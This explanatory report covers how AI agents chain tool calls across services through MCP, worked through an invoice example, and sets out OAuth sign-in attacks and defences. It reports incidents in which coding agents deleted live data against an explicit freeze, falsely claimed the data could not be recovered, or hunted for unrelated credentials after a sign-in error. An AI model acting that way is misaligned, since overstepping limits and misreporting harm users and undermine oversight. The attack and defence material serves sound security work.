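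On Scale AI's leaderboard in October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 (88.1%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (87.2%) were effectively tied for first, since each score has a margin of error of about two points. Meta, which makes Muse Spark, has owned 49% of Scale AI since 2025. Scores from before April 2026 aren't comparable with later ones, because Scale AI then changed the judge, allowed retries after temporary errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8% after these changes, although the model was the same.

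Bandi and colleagues also used software to diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 earlier models. The best of these models passed 82.2% of the tasks. The right-hand column shows how each cause of failure could apply to the invoice.

| Main cause | Share of failures | How it might look for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | The agent finishes without telling Dana |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | It pays the bill instead of entering it |
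| Combined results wrongly | 12.0% | It reports another invoice's due date |
| Called no tool | 10.5% | It explains how to enter a bill |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% | It gives up after a rejected date |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% | It uses the work calendar |
| Misread a result | 7.6% | It takes the subtotal for the total |
| Wrote malformed arguments | 6.9% | It sends "30 November" |
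| Invented facts | 4.1% | It makes up an invoice number |
| Reasoned wrongly | 4.1% | It miscounts 30 days |
| Broke a stated condition | 1.7% | It ignores "only unpaid invoices" |

In MCP-Atlas, only 36.7% of the failures involved the tool calls, and the rest came from understanding the task or using the results. Anthropic calls wrong tools and wrong arguments the most common failures, but in MCP-Atlas these two together account for only 15.9%. The two findings may both hold, because the models in MCP-Atlas chose from 15 tools rather than hundreds. The pattern changes as models improve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped too early in under 4% of their failures, but combined results wrongly in 20% and 25%, respectively.

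Wrong-tool failures account for about 3% of all runs. This figure probably understates the danger for tasks that change something, because the judge evaluates only the final answer and would miss an event added to the wrong calendar.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which a script written for each task checks the final state of the applications. It has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools, and each task takes about 20 rounds of calls. Many start with realistic clutter, such as a full inbox. In one, the agent collects homework from emails, runs each student's program, and enters a 10 or a 0 in the course software. If a student submitted twice, the agent must use only the latest version.

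The best model completed 38.6% of these tasks in October 2025. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 54.6%, according to the leaderboard on the project's website (Toolathlon, *The Tool Decathlon*). Newer models have come out since, so these scores are out of date, but they show how much results depend on the type of test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 78.2% on MCP-Atlas but 48.8% on the Tool Decathlon.

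Two smaller benchmarks provide less evidence about chains of tool calls across companies. MCP-Universe has 231 tasks on 11 servers and checks some answers against live data, but Li and colleagues found that only 10% of its tasks involve more than one application. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) has 95 tasks with 527 tools on 70 servers, and a language model scores the results. It started from 5,588 server configurations and excluded those that needed an access key. This makes the test easy to reproduce but leaves out most services where people keep private accounts.

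### Small error rates over many calls

Suppose each call succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Two calls both succeed 96.0% of the time (0.98²), all seven of the invoice's calls succeed 86.8% of the time (0.98⁷), and thirty calls all succeed 54.5% of the time (0.98³⁰). For all seven calls to succeed 99% of the time, each would have to succeed 99.86% of the time.

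These figures improve quickly if the agent repairs its errors. If it notices and repairs half of them, the effective success rate per call rises from 98% to 99%, and the chance of a clean run rises to 93.2% for seven calls and 74.0% for thirty. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance for thirty calls is 94.2%. But an agent can repair only the errors it can detect. When a server rejects "30 November", it returns an error message the model can act on. When the agent sends a message to the wrong Dana, it gets a confirmation of delivery, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

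Errors are rarely independent. If the model misreads the due date in the email, it copies the same wrong date into the accounts program, the calendar and the message. With a 2% failure rate per call, the chance that all seven calls succeed is between 86%, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, and 98%, if they always occur together. For thirty calls, the range is 40% to 98%. When errors tend to occur together, more runs are free of errors, but the runs that fail contain more of them. A user who checks the calendar against the accounts program won't notice the wrong date, because the two match.

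Errors also repeat from one attempt to the next. On Toolathlon, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.8% of the tasks on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have completed 11.6% of them on all three attempts and 86.6% on at least one. It actually completed 34.3% on all three and 62.0% on at least one. On CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 67% of the tasks on one attempt and 58% on all three, compared with the 30% expected under the same assumptions. Retrying helps less than it would under those assumptions because some tasks are consistently easy for a model and others consistently hard.

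### When the chain stops halfway

Suppose the agent fails after the fourth call, perhaps because the host crashes. The invoice is in the user's files and the accounts program contains a $4,200 bill, but the calendar has no event and Dana has heard nothing. If the host shows no error, the user may assume everything is done. If they notice and repeat the request, they may get two copies of the file and two bills.

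A database avoids this with a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Separate databases can share a transaction if a coordinator has each one prepare and hold its change, then applies them all once every database is ready. The invoice involves five services run by three companies with no such arrangement. To take part in one, the accounts company would have to lock part of its customer's books while it waited for the chat company, and keep it locked if the coordinator crashed. Public web services rarely support shared transactions, MCP has no operation for them, and a message that Dana has already read couldn't be withdrawn anyway.

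The host can instead record each step and resume from the one that failed. Before each call that changes something, it saves the step and an idempotency key, which lets the server recognize a retry. After a crash, the host repeats the unfinished call with the same key, which prevents a second bill. The agent then moves on to the calendar. This works only with servers that accept such keys and store them until the retry arrives.

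Sometimes the user wants to undo the agent's work, for instance because the invoice turns out to be fake. The agent then needs compensating actions, which are new operations that counteract earlier ones. It would void the bill and delete the saved file, normally in the reverse order of the original steps. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described chains of operations with such compensations in 1987 and called them sagas. Compensation can't always restore the earlier state. A voided bill stays in the books, a correction to Dana is a second message, and if somebody has already paid the $4,200, voiding the bill won't bring the money back. The agent can limit the damage by sending the message, which it can't take back, only after the bill and the event exist.

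A preview can catch mistakes before there is anything to reverse. The accounts server could return the bill it would create, with the supplier, amount and date, without saving it. The host could then show the user the whole plan at once: one file, one bill, one event and one message. Because the data may change between the preview and the action, the server should tie each preview to the version of the data it used and reject the action if that version is out of date.

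When the agent finishes, the host should check the services directly rather than rely on the agent's summary. It can search the accounts program for the builder's invoice number, confirm that there is exactly one bill for $4,200, and look for the event on 30 November. These calls only read data, so they are safe to repeat, and a simple program can compare the results with the plan. If the plan has the wrong date, the check will still pass, so someone has to compare the plan with the invoice.

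### Accidents without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It ran a database command anyway and erased the application's live data, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. He posted the exchange publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

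The model ran a destructive command against an explicit instruction and gave false information about recovery. Neither error would have caused data loss if the agent hadn't been able to write to the live database while it was still developing the application. Lemkin's freeze on changes existed only as text in the conversation, so no software enforced it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

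The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the model carried on as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. The agent gave one file after another the same name, and each overwrote the one before. The model erred by not checking whether the folder existed, which would have taken one harmless command. The loss was permanent because the agent could overwrite files without warning and Gupta had no backup.

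The user's own decisions played a larger part in a case from February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up another website. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services according to a file that lists what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so the agent created duplicates of services that were already running. After he supplied the file, the agent began to clean up and ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the file, including, in this case, the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

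By Grigorev's account, the agent treated the command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. It wrongly assumed that the list contained only duplicates. But Grigorev had put both sites in one list to save a little money, had let the agent run such commands itself, and had kept the automatic backups where the same command could delete them. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, moved his backups to where Terraform could not delete them, and began to review every destructive command himself.

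## How an agent signs in to each service

The invoice request reaches five services, and each must check whose account to open, which software is calling and what that software may do. The user's sign-in to the assistant provides these details to the mail, file and calendar services. The accounting and chat services are run by companies that don't take part in that sign-in, so each needs separate proof of these details.

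### Passwords, keys and tokens

The user could give the assistant their password for the accounts program. The company that runs the program then couldn't tell the assistant from the user, and the assistant could do anything the user can, including change the password. To end the assistant's access, the user would have to choose a new password, which would also lock out every other program that had the old one.

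A static key is a long random string that the user creates in the accounts program's settings and pastes into the host. The user can delete it without changing the password, and some services let the user limit what it does. But it usually works until somebody deletes it, and anyone with a copy can use it. Three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot can use such keys, according to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*. An administrator creates the key, typically under a person's account or a service account, and uploads it to Microsoft. Copilot then sends it with every request to the plugin's service.

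Static keys persist partly because many services don't support anything better. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database took keys from command lines or environment settings. These often come from a configuration file that the host manages. If the host stores that file carelessly, other programs on the computer can read the keys.

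OAuth is the web's usual standard for delegated access. For example, it lets a printing website fetch a customer's photos from another company's storage without the customer's password. The customer signs in on the storage company's page and approves the request. That company's authorization server then issues an access token, which works for one program, carries named permissions called scopes, and normally expires.

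| | Password | Static key | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the accounts company tell the assistant from the user? | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| What can a thief do with it? | Anything the user can | Whatever the key allows, until someone deletes it | Whatever the scopes allow, until it expires |
| How does the user withdraw it? | By changing the password | By deleting the key | By disconnecting the assistant |

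MCP's OAuth rules cover servers that hosts reach over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* says that a server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the host should instead take its credentials from its environment. Static keys are therefore still normal for these local servers.

### Connecting the accounts program

The first time the client calls the accounts server, it has no token, and the server refuses:

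```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.accounts.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="bills:write"
```

The server's refusal keeps anonymous callers out. It also specifies where the client can find sign-in details and which permission to request, so the client doesn't have to ask for every permission the server offers.

The client downloads the document at that address, which names the accounts company's authorization server, `login.accounts.example`. It then downloads a second document from that server, which lists the addresses for consent and for tokens and gives the server's name, called the issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard this second document unless the issuer exactly matches the name the client used to build the download address. Without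 this check, the client could accept a document that an attacker published on their own site under the accounts company's name.

Discovery adds a risk because the client fetches addresses that an unfamiliar server supplies. A hostile server could supply an address inside the network where the host runs, such as the one where cloud computers get their credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that run on servers to guard against this, and recommends that they block private network addresses.

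Next the client opens the user's browser at the consent page. The link would look like this, with line breaks added and special characters left unencoded:

```text
https://login.accounts.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
  &scope=bills:write
  &resource=https://mcp.accounts.example/mcp
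  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=n7Qx2LpV
```

The `client_id` identifies the assistant. The user signs in on the accounts company's page, so the assistant never receives the password, and the page shows which program is requesting which permission. After the user approves, the authorization server must check that the `redirect_uri` exactly matches an address registered for the assistant, because a loose match could deliver the code to an attacker's site. The server then sends the browser to that address with a short-lived code and the random `state` value from the original request. If the returned `state` doesn't match the one sent, the assistant should discard the response, which stops an attacker from slipping their own response into the user's browser.

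The code travels through the browser, where a malicious extension or another app might copy it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes the copy useless. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random secret and puts only its hash in the link, as the `code_challenge`. After receiving the code, the client sends it and the secret directly to the authorization server, which hashes the secret and checks the result against the `code_challenge`. A thief who copied the code and the link still lacks the secret, which can't feasibly be worked out from its hash. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

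The authorization server answers with an access token. Many tokens are signed documents with contents like these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.accounts.example",
  "sub": "user_2041",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "bills:write",
  "aud": "https://mcp.accounts.example/mcp",
  "exp": 1795172400
}
```

Three fields in the token answer the accounts company's three questions. `sub` identifies the user, `client_id` identifies the software, and `scope` lists what the software may do. The token expires at `exp`, which here is 11:00 UTC on 20 November 2026. `aud`, the audience, identifies the one server that should accept the token. Its value comes from the `resource` value in the link, known as a resource indicator, which the client sends again when it exchanges the code for the token.

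A token's audience matters most when several services trust the same authorization server, as they often do inside a company. A malicious chat server receives a token with every call and could try to use it on the accounts server. The accounts server must reject the token because its audience is the chat server. This protection depends on the authorization server supporting resource indicators. Clients must send the indicator either way, but an authorization server that doesn't support it may issue a token with no audience. The MCP server must then verify in another way that the token was meant for it, or reject the call.

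From then on, the client sends the token in a header with every request. It must not put the token in the web address, because addresses are often logged. The server returns 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and should return 403 if the token lacks a required permission. The client can then ask the user to grant wider permission. These checks don't prevent planted text from leading the agent to misuse a valid token.

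If an access token lasts an hour, the user would have to sign in every hour. To avoid this, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for a new access token without involving the user. A desktop application can't reliably keep a secret of its own, so for such clients the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time it is used. If a thief and the client both try to use the same refresh token, the server detects the theft on the second attempt.

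The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules are weakest on ending access. They include no step for revoking it, and the list of standards they build on omits OAuth's 2013 revocation standard. The user can normally disconnect the assistant in the accounts program's settings, but removing the server from the host may leave the permission in place in the accounts program. Even after the user disconnects, a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry will accept the token until its `exp` time, though the token's short life limits the damage.

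### Identifying software nobody has heard of

The consent page is useful only if the name on it is correct. A developer who connects a program to one well-known service usually registers it there by hand and receives a client ID. This doesn't suit MCP, because a server may not exist yet when the client's developers release their software (Carleton and Parecki, 2025, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*).

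MCP first handled this through Dynamic Client Registration. The client sends its name and return addresses to the authorization server, which immediately creates a client ID. Registration is automatic, but the server relies on the client to give its real name, so any program can register as "Example Assistant". The server also has to store a growing number of registrations and decide when to delete them.

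With a Client ID Metadata Document, the assistant's maker publishes a small file, and the file's web address serves as the client ID:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, confirms that the `client_id` inside matches the file's address, and accepts only the return addresses listed there. An impostor can still copy the name, but can't copy the domain or add a return address to someone else's file. The accounts company can accept every client or only those on domains it trusts. The same ID works at every authorization server that supports the method, so the assistant doesn't have to register again when a service changes its authorization server.

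The method has a gap for programs on the user's own computer, which often receive the code at a local address. Malicious software on that computer can present the real assistant's client ID and listen at a local address. The authorization server then reads the real assistant's file and shows the user the real assistant's name. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge this and note that Dynamic Client Registration has the same problem. The Model Context Protocol recommends an extra warning when a client lists only local addresses. It also requires the authorization server to show where the code will go, but few users will know what "localhost" means.

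According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that supports all the registration options should first use an ID registered by hand, if it has one, then try a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If all of these fail, it asks the user to enter the client's details.

### The mix-up attack

An agent's client may deal with a dozen authorization servers, and one of them may belong to an attacker. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that the attacker then only has to get the client to attribute a response to the wrong server, and doesn't have to break any encryption.

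Suppose the user adds a receipt scanner, and an attacker runs both its MCP server and its authorization server. The assistant records that it is signing in to the receipt scanner and opens the attacker's authorization server in the browser. That server immediately redirects the browser to the accounts company's consent page. The redirected request contains the assistant's own client ID, return address and PKCE hash, but lists the accounts server as the `resource`. The user sees a genuine page from a company they trust and approves the request. The accounts company sends an authorization code to the assistant. Because the assistant still has the receipt scanner on record, it sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that gives access to the user's books.

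PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the PKCE secret to the attacker along with the authorization code. The resource indicator doesn't help either, because the attacker rewrites it on the way.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposes an issuer check as the remedy. The accounts company's authorization server adds its name to the response that carries the code. The client compares this name, character by character, with the one it recorded before opening the browser, and stops if they differ. Another OAuth defence is to use a different return address for each authorization server, but Lauber rejects it for MCP because a metadata document is a fixed file that can't list an address for every server the client might connect to.

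Clients must now make this comparison whenever a response contains an issuer, but authorization servers are only advised to include one. If a server neither includes its issuer nor advertises that it does, the client may proceed, and the attack still works. The user is therefore protected only if the honest company has updated its authorization server. The maintainers expect to require the issuer in a future revision.

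### From no common method to a long list of checks

MCP launched without any standard way to sign in, and its maintainers have revised the rules four times since.

| Revision | What it changed for signing in |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing in common; each server's developer chose a method |
| March 2025 | Introduced OAuth, with preset addresses for consent, tokens and registration |
| June 2025 | Made servers publish the location of their authorization server, and made clients send resource indicators |
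| November 2025 | Recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, added a second discovery format, and let servers request extra scopes when a call needs them |
| July 2026 | Made clients check the issuer, tied stored client credentials to the server that issued them, and deprecated Dynamic Client Registration |

Before June 2025, a client that found no sign-in details could guess addresses on the server, such as `/authorize` and `/register`. Descope, which sells sign-in software, notes that the June revision removed this fallback. The November revision changed Dynamic Client Registration from recommended to permitted (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the next revision deprecated it. The twelve-month rule on removals keeps it in the protocol until at least 28 July 2027.

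The official July 2026 changelog for the Model Context Protocol lists the issuer check under "minor changes", although the check blocks one way into a user's accounts. The changelog omits some other changes to the authorization rules, which now include guidance on refresh tokens and recommend that a client requesting a new permission also request the ones it already had. The November 2025 version had no section on refresh tokens and left it to servers to repeat the permissions a client already had.

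The July revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026). Under it, clients must use PKCE, send resource indicators and check any issuer they receive. MCP servers must publish their sign-in details and check each token's audience. Short-lived tokens, metadata documents and including the issuer in responses are recommendations. Authorization is still optional, so a server that requires no sign-in also complies with MCP.

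### A proxy that can be turned against its users

Some services have no MCP server of their own. If the chat company were one of these, another firm could run a proxy, an MCP server that passes calls on to the chat company's ordinary web interface. The chat company might let the firm register only one client, so every assistant that connects through the proxy would reach the chat company under the same ID, `chat-proxy`.

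A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it for a person who lacks that authority. The proxy can become one as follows:

1. The user connects their assistant through the proxy and approves `chat-proxy` on the chat company's consent page. The page leaves a cookie in the browser to record the approval.
2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy, with a return address on the attacker's site, and sends the user a link.
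3. The user clicks. The chat company finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
4. The proxy exchanges that code for a chat token, creates a code of its own for the malicious client, and sends it to the attacker's site.
5. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can now read and send chat messages as the user.

PKCE does not stop the attack, because the attacker started the process and holds the matching secret. The attack needs four conditions at once: a single shared ID, open registration at the proxy, a cookie that skips consent, and a proxy that never asks the user about the new client. The proxy's operator can always remove the last condition. The Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to show its own consent page for each new client before it forwards anyone to the chat company. The page must show the client's name, the permissions and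 the return address, and any cookie that records the user's answer must apply only to that client.

Real proxies have failed in similar ways. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, reports that the security firm Obsidian Security demonstrated one-click account takeovers through proxies that shared one client ID and didn't tie the `state` value to the user's browser session.

A proxy can also handle tokens insecurely. In the correct arrangement, the assistant has a token for the proxy, and the proxy has a separate token for the chat company. With token passthrough, the proxy instead accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it unchanged. This saves the proxy's developers from storing tokens for every user, but it defeats the audience check, so a thief who stole a chat token elsewhere could use it through the proxy. The chat company's logs might attribute the calls to the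 wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate, and any limits that depend on knowing the caller stop working. MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens that weren't issued for them and from passing on the tokens they receive.

Even a proxy that works correctly is an attractive target, because it holds working chat tokens for all its users. An assistant that connects directly to the chat company avoids that risk.

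### Who checks the handles

A valid token proves who is calling, but the server still has to check whether that caller is allowed to access what they request. For example, `bill_58` is the handle for a bill that the agent builds in stages. If the tool looks up the bill by its handle alone, another customer of the accounts company could read or change it by sending that handle with their own valid token. They could guess a handle this simple without having to steal it. The server should therefore store each bill under the user's identity as well as the handle, and take that identity from the token, never from the call's arguments.

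The security vendor Backslash Security argues that the July 2026 revision made this problem worse. It says the old sessions were tied to a user or connection and the protocol validated them centrally, while handles have "zero built-in binding" and each developer checks them differently.

The old sessions were less secure than this suggests. The earlier edition of *Security Best Practices* for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only recommended that servers tie a session to a user, and the current edition makes almost the same recommendation for handles. Alexander, who proposed the change, reports that the session manager in MCP's official Python kit used only the session identifier to route requests. Anyone with an account on the server and another person's leaked identifier could take over that person's session.

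Backslash is also right that handles appear in more places than session identifiers did, including conversations, logs and prompts that one agent passes to another. It is right, too, that a kit can't check handles automatically, because it can't tell them from other text, whereas a fix to the Python kit's session manager would have protected every server built on it. Servers also had to make session identifiers unpredictable, but they are only advised to do so for handles.

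The change affects few existing servers. Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP repositories. It classified 90% as never referring to a session identifier, 2.5% as using one to keep track of application data, and 0.5% as tying sign-in data to one. We can't tell from the survey how many developers will now create handles, or how many of them will check the owner. Servers with no sign-in have no owner to check, so Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits in each handle and a limited lifetime, as for a password-reset link.

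### One sign-in for a whole company

A company with 300 employees who each connect twelve services would need 3,600 consent screens. Most of these employees would click "allow" on behalf of an employer who may never have considered whether to grant the access. Enterprise-managed authorization replaces these screens with decisions by the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in to their work software. It is now an official MCP extension, according to Descope, and uses a method that vendors call Cross App Access. *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (Auth0, 2026) describes it as shifting authorization from the individual to the organization. Auth0 has an interest in this shift because it belongs to Okta, which sells identity providers.

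An employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the host a signed statement of who they are. When the agent first needs the accounts program, the host sends this statement back to the identity provider and requests access. If the administrator's policy allows this employee to use this assistant with the accounts program, the identity provider issues an identity assertion grant, a short-lived signed document addressed to the accounts company's authorization server. That server verifies the signature and exchanges the document for an ordinary access token, and the calls proceed as before. The employee sees no consent screen. An administrator makes twelve decisions, replacing the 3,600 that 300 people would otherwise make.

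The employer can also end access in one place. When someone leaves, the administrator disables one account, and the host can't get new grants for that person. Tokens already issued still work until they expire, and a long-lived refresh token from the accounts company could extend access long after the account is disabled.

This arrangement makes the identity provider a far more valuable target for attackers. Someone who controls it can obtain tokens for any employee at any connected service, without triggering a consent page that might alert someone. The accounts company also has to accept the employer's word that a person agreed, or didn't need to. That is reasonable for company books, which belong to the employer, but much less reasonable for an employee's private mail. The arrangement doesn't help people who use an assistant at home, because they have no administrator to decide for them.

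### Recording which agent acted

The token for the accounts program identifies the user and the assistant, but not the agent. If the company's assistant runs one agent for invoices and another for travel, both present the same `client_id`, and a $4,200 bill appears in the records as the work of `user_2041`. An accountant who finds a mistake in the bill can't tell whether the user asked for it or which agent created it. The name that a client puts in each request doesn't settle this, because it doesn't prove the sender's identity.

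OAuth already has a place for the missing information. Its token exchange standard, published in 2020, defines a field called `act`, for "actor", alongside the user's identity:

```json
{
  "sub": "user_2041",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/invoices" }
}
```

If that agent passes the work to a second one, the second becomes the actor and the first moves to an `act` field nested inside the second's entry. Under the standard, a server decides what to allow based only on the user and the current actor, and keeps the earlier actors for the record. *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the IETF in 2025, would identify the agent sooner, by having the client name it in the consent request so that the user approves that particular agent. The agent would then present its own credential when the client exchanges the authorization code.

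If each agent had its own identity, the accounts company could let people enter bills of any size but hold an agent's bills over $1,000 for review. It could also block one faulty agent without disconnecting the whole assistant. But someone would have to issue, protect and withdraw credentials for each agent, including agents that may exist for only a few minutes. The `act` field is also only as reliable as the software that assigns it. If a host gives all its agents the same identity, the accountant still can't tell them apart. MCP's core rules don't require the field.

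### What servers do in practice

Researchers have measured how far real servers follow these rules. Their figures differ widely, mainly because they counted different things.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) is the largest study of running servers. It identified about 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% of them exposed their tools without authentication. Some of these may be harmless, since a server that only searches public documentation has little to protect. The study also looked for nine kinds of sign-in flaw in 119 testable servers that used OAuth. All 119 had at least one, and the work led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Servers that outsiders can test may not be typical of all those that use OAuth, and one flaw doesn't always let an attacker in. Still, the flaws in all 119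 suggest that developers find OAuth hard to implement correctly.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the open internet and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This is compatible with the 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a static key or token. Most of the 414 either had no authentication or used fixed tokens, and in the cases that the researchers reported to developers, those tokens were often predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools for running operating-system commands that required no sign-in, which lets anyone who has such a server's address take control of it.

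Astrix, a company that sells protection for keys and service accounts, examined the source code of more than 5,200 distinct open-source MCP servers rather than testing live ones (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. The OAuth figure is low partly because many open-source servers run on the user's computer, where the protocol advises against the OAuth flow. Published code also includes abandoned experiments, and Astrix counted each project once regardless of how many people used it, so the 8.5% doesn't measure what share of people's connections use OAuth.

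## What the agent may do, and when it must ask

An access token shows a service what the agent may do, but not whether the user wanted a particular operation today. For the invoice, the tokens and the request might compare like this:

| Service | What the token permits | What the request calls for | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reading all mail and sending to anyone | Reading one message | Forward old invoices to a stranger |
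| Files | Reading, changing and deleting any file | Saving one file | Overwrite last year's invoice |
| Accounts | Creating bills of any size | One bill for $4,200 | Create a bill for $42,000 |
| Calendar | Changing any event | One event on 30 November | Delete a meeting |
| Chat | Reading channels and posting to anyone | One message to Dana | Post private mail to the whole team |

Every action in the last column would pass the service's own checks, because the token is genuine and has the right scope.

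Agents can do more than they were asked to, even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third hit a sign-in error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials, which would have given it access nobody had granted for the task.

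### The combined authority of several tokens

The mail service lets the agent read mail, and the chat company lets it post messages. An agent with both tokens can send mail into chat, though neither company agreed to that. An agent that can read from and write to all five services has 20 routes from one service to another (5 × 4), and a sixth service adds ten more. The attack on GitHub users described in the next section worked because one agent could reach both public and private repositories.

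In such a transfer, the mail service records a normal read and the chat service records a normal post, and neither can detect that the post contains text from the user's mail. Only the host handles both calls, so only it can enforce a rule such as "text from the user's mail may go to Dana and nobody else".

In practice, developers often give a model unrestricted access to data and tools because it can use only those it knows about, as Wu, Yang and colleagues explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs.

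### Narrower permissions

Developers can narrow an agent's authority in several ways, and the narrower options take more work.

| Permission | For the invoice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad standing scope | Read and send all mail until the user disconnects | Operations outside the scope | Almost nothing after setup |
| Scope added when needed | Mail starts as read-only, and the host requests sending later | Sending before the user has ever needed it | A consent page for each new scope |
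| Short-lived task permission | Create one bill within ten minutes | Calls outside the task or after it | Software must work out a permission for each request |
| Limit on arguments | Bills for this builder up to $5,000, messages to Dana only | The right tool with the wrong values | Someone must know the correct values and check them |

Adding scopes when needed works less well over time, because the agent may keep scopes it no longer needs. An agent allowed to send one email in March may still have the sending scope in November, when its task is only to read an invoice. Permissions need to specify the task as well as expire quickly, because even a token that lasts ten minutes can let the agent send all the user's mail to a stranger.

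Limits on a tool call's arguments can be the most precise, but few services offer a scope as narrow as "this folder" or "this recipient". The host can apply such limits itself because every call passes through it, but it needs a way to determine which values are right. Many defences accept or reject a value based on its source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows why checking the source isn't enough. If a user asks an agent to send a summary "to my manager", a trusted source could supply someone else's address, and the check would accept it. The paper's system therefore also checks each important argument against the user's request.

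*ToolFence* (2026) uses a language model to judge each call, and labels every argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the agent's model. A value is strongly supported if it appears word for word in the user's request. A value copied from a tool's output is acceptable only if the request supports using it. For the invoice, the user asked for the details in the builder's email, so $4,200 is acceptable as the amount of the bill. An email address in the same message isn't acceptable as the recipient of old invoices, because the user never asked the agent to send any.

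The easiest limit to set is an instruction to the model. *OverAct* (2026) includes an agent prompt with the instruction "Only perform actions explicitly requested by the user." Lemkin similarly told Replit's agent to make no more changes, but it erased his database anyway. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues told an agent to declare its intent before every change, but it made a declaration in only 14 of the 30 runs in which it changed something.

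### Deriving permission from the request

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers tries to produce task permissions automatically. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, place a gateway between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

1. The gateway takes the user's own message as the only source of authority. Emails, web pages, tool results and the model's earlier replies can inform the plan but can't authorize anything.
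2. A classifier turns the message into an "intent certificate". This short-lived record lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading or creating, along with the records they may touch, the largest permitted effect, a confidence level and an expiry time.
3. The gateway removes every tool that the certificate doesn't justify from the list the model receives.
4. When the model requests a call, the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate. It then refuses, asks the user to clarify, creates a draft, previews the effect, asks for confirmation or carries out the call.

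The gateway can carry out a call only if three conditions hold together:

> existing permissions allow the call **and** the certificate is valid **and** the call fits the certificate

Because the existing permissions are one of the conditions, a mistaken or manipulated classifier cannot give the agent more authority than it already had. It can still fail to limit the agent to what the user asked for, depending on how precise the certificate is.

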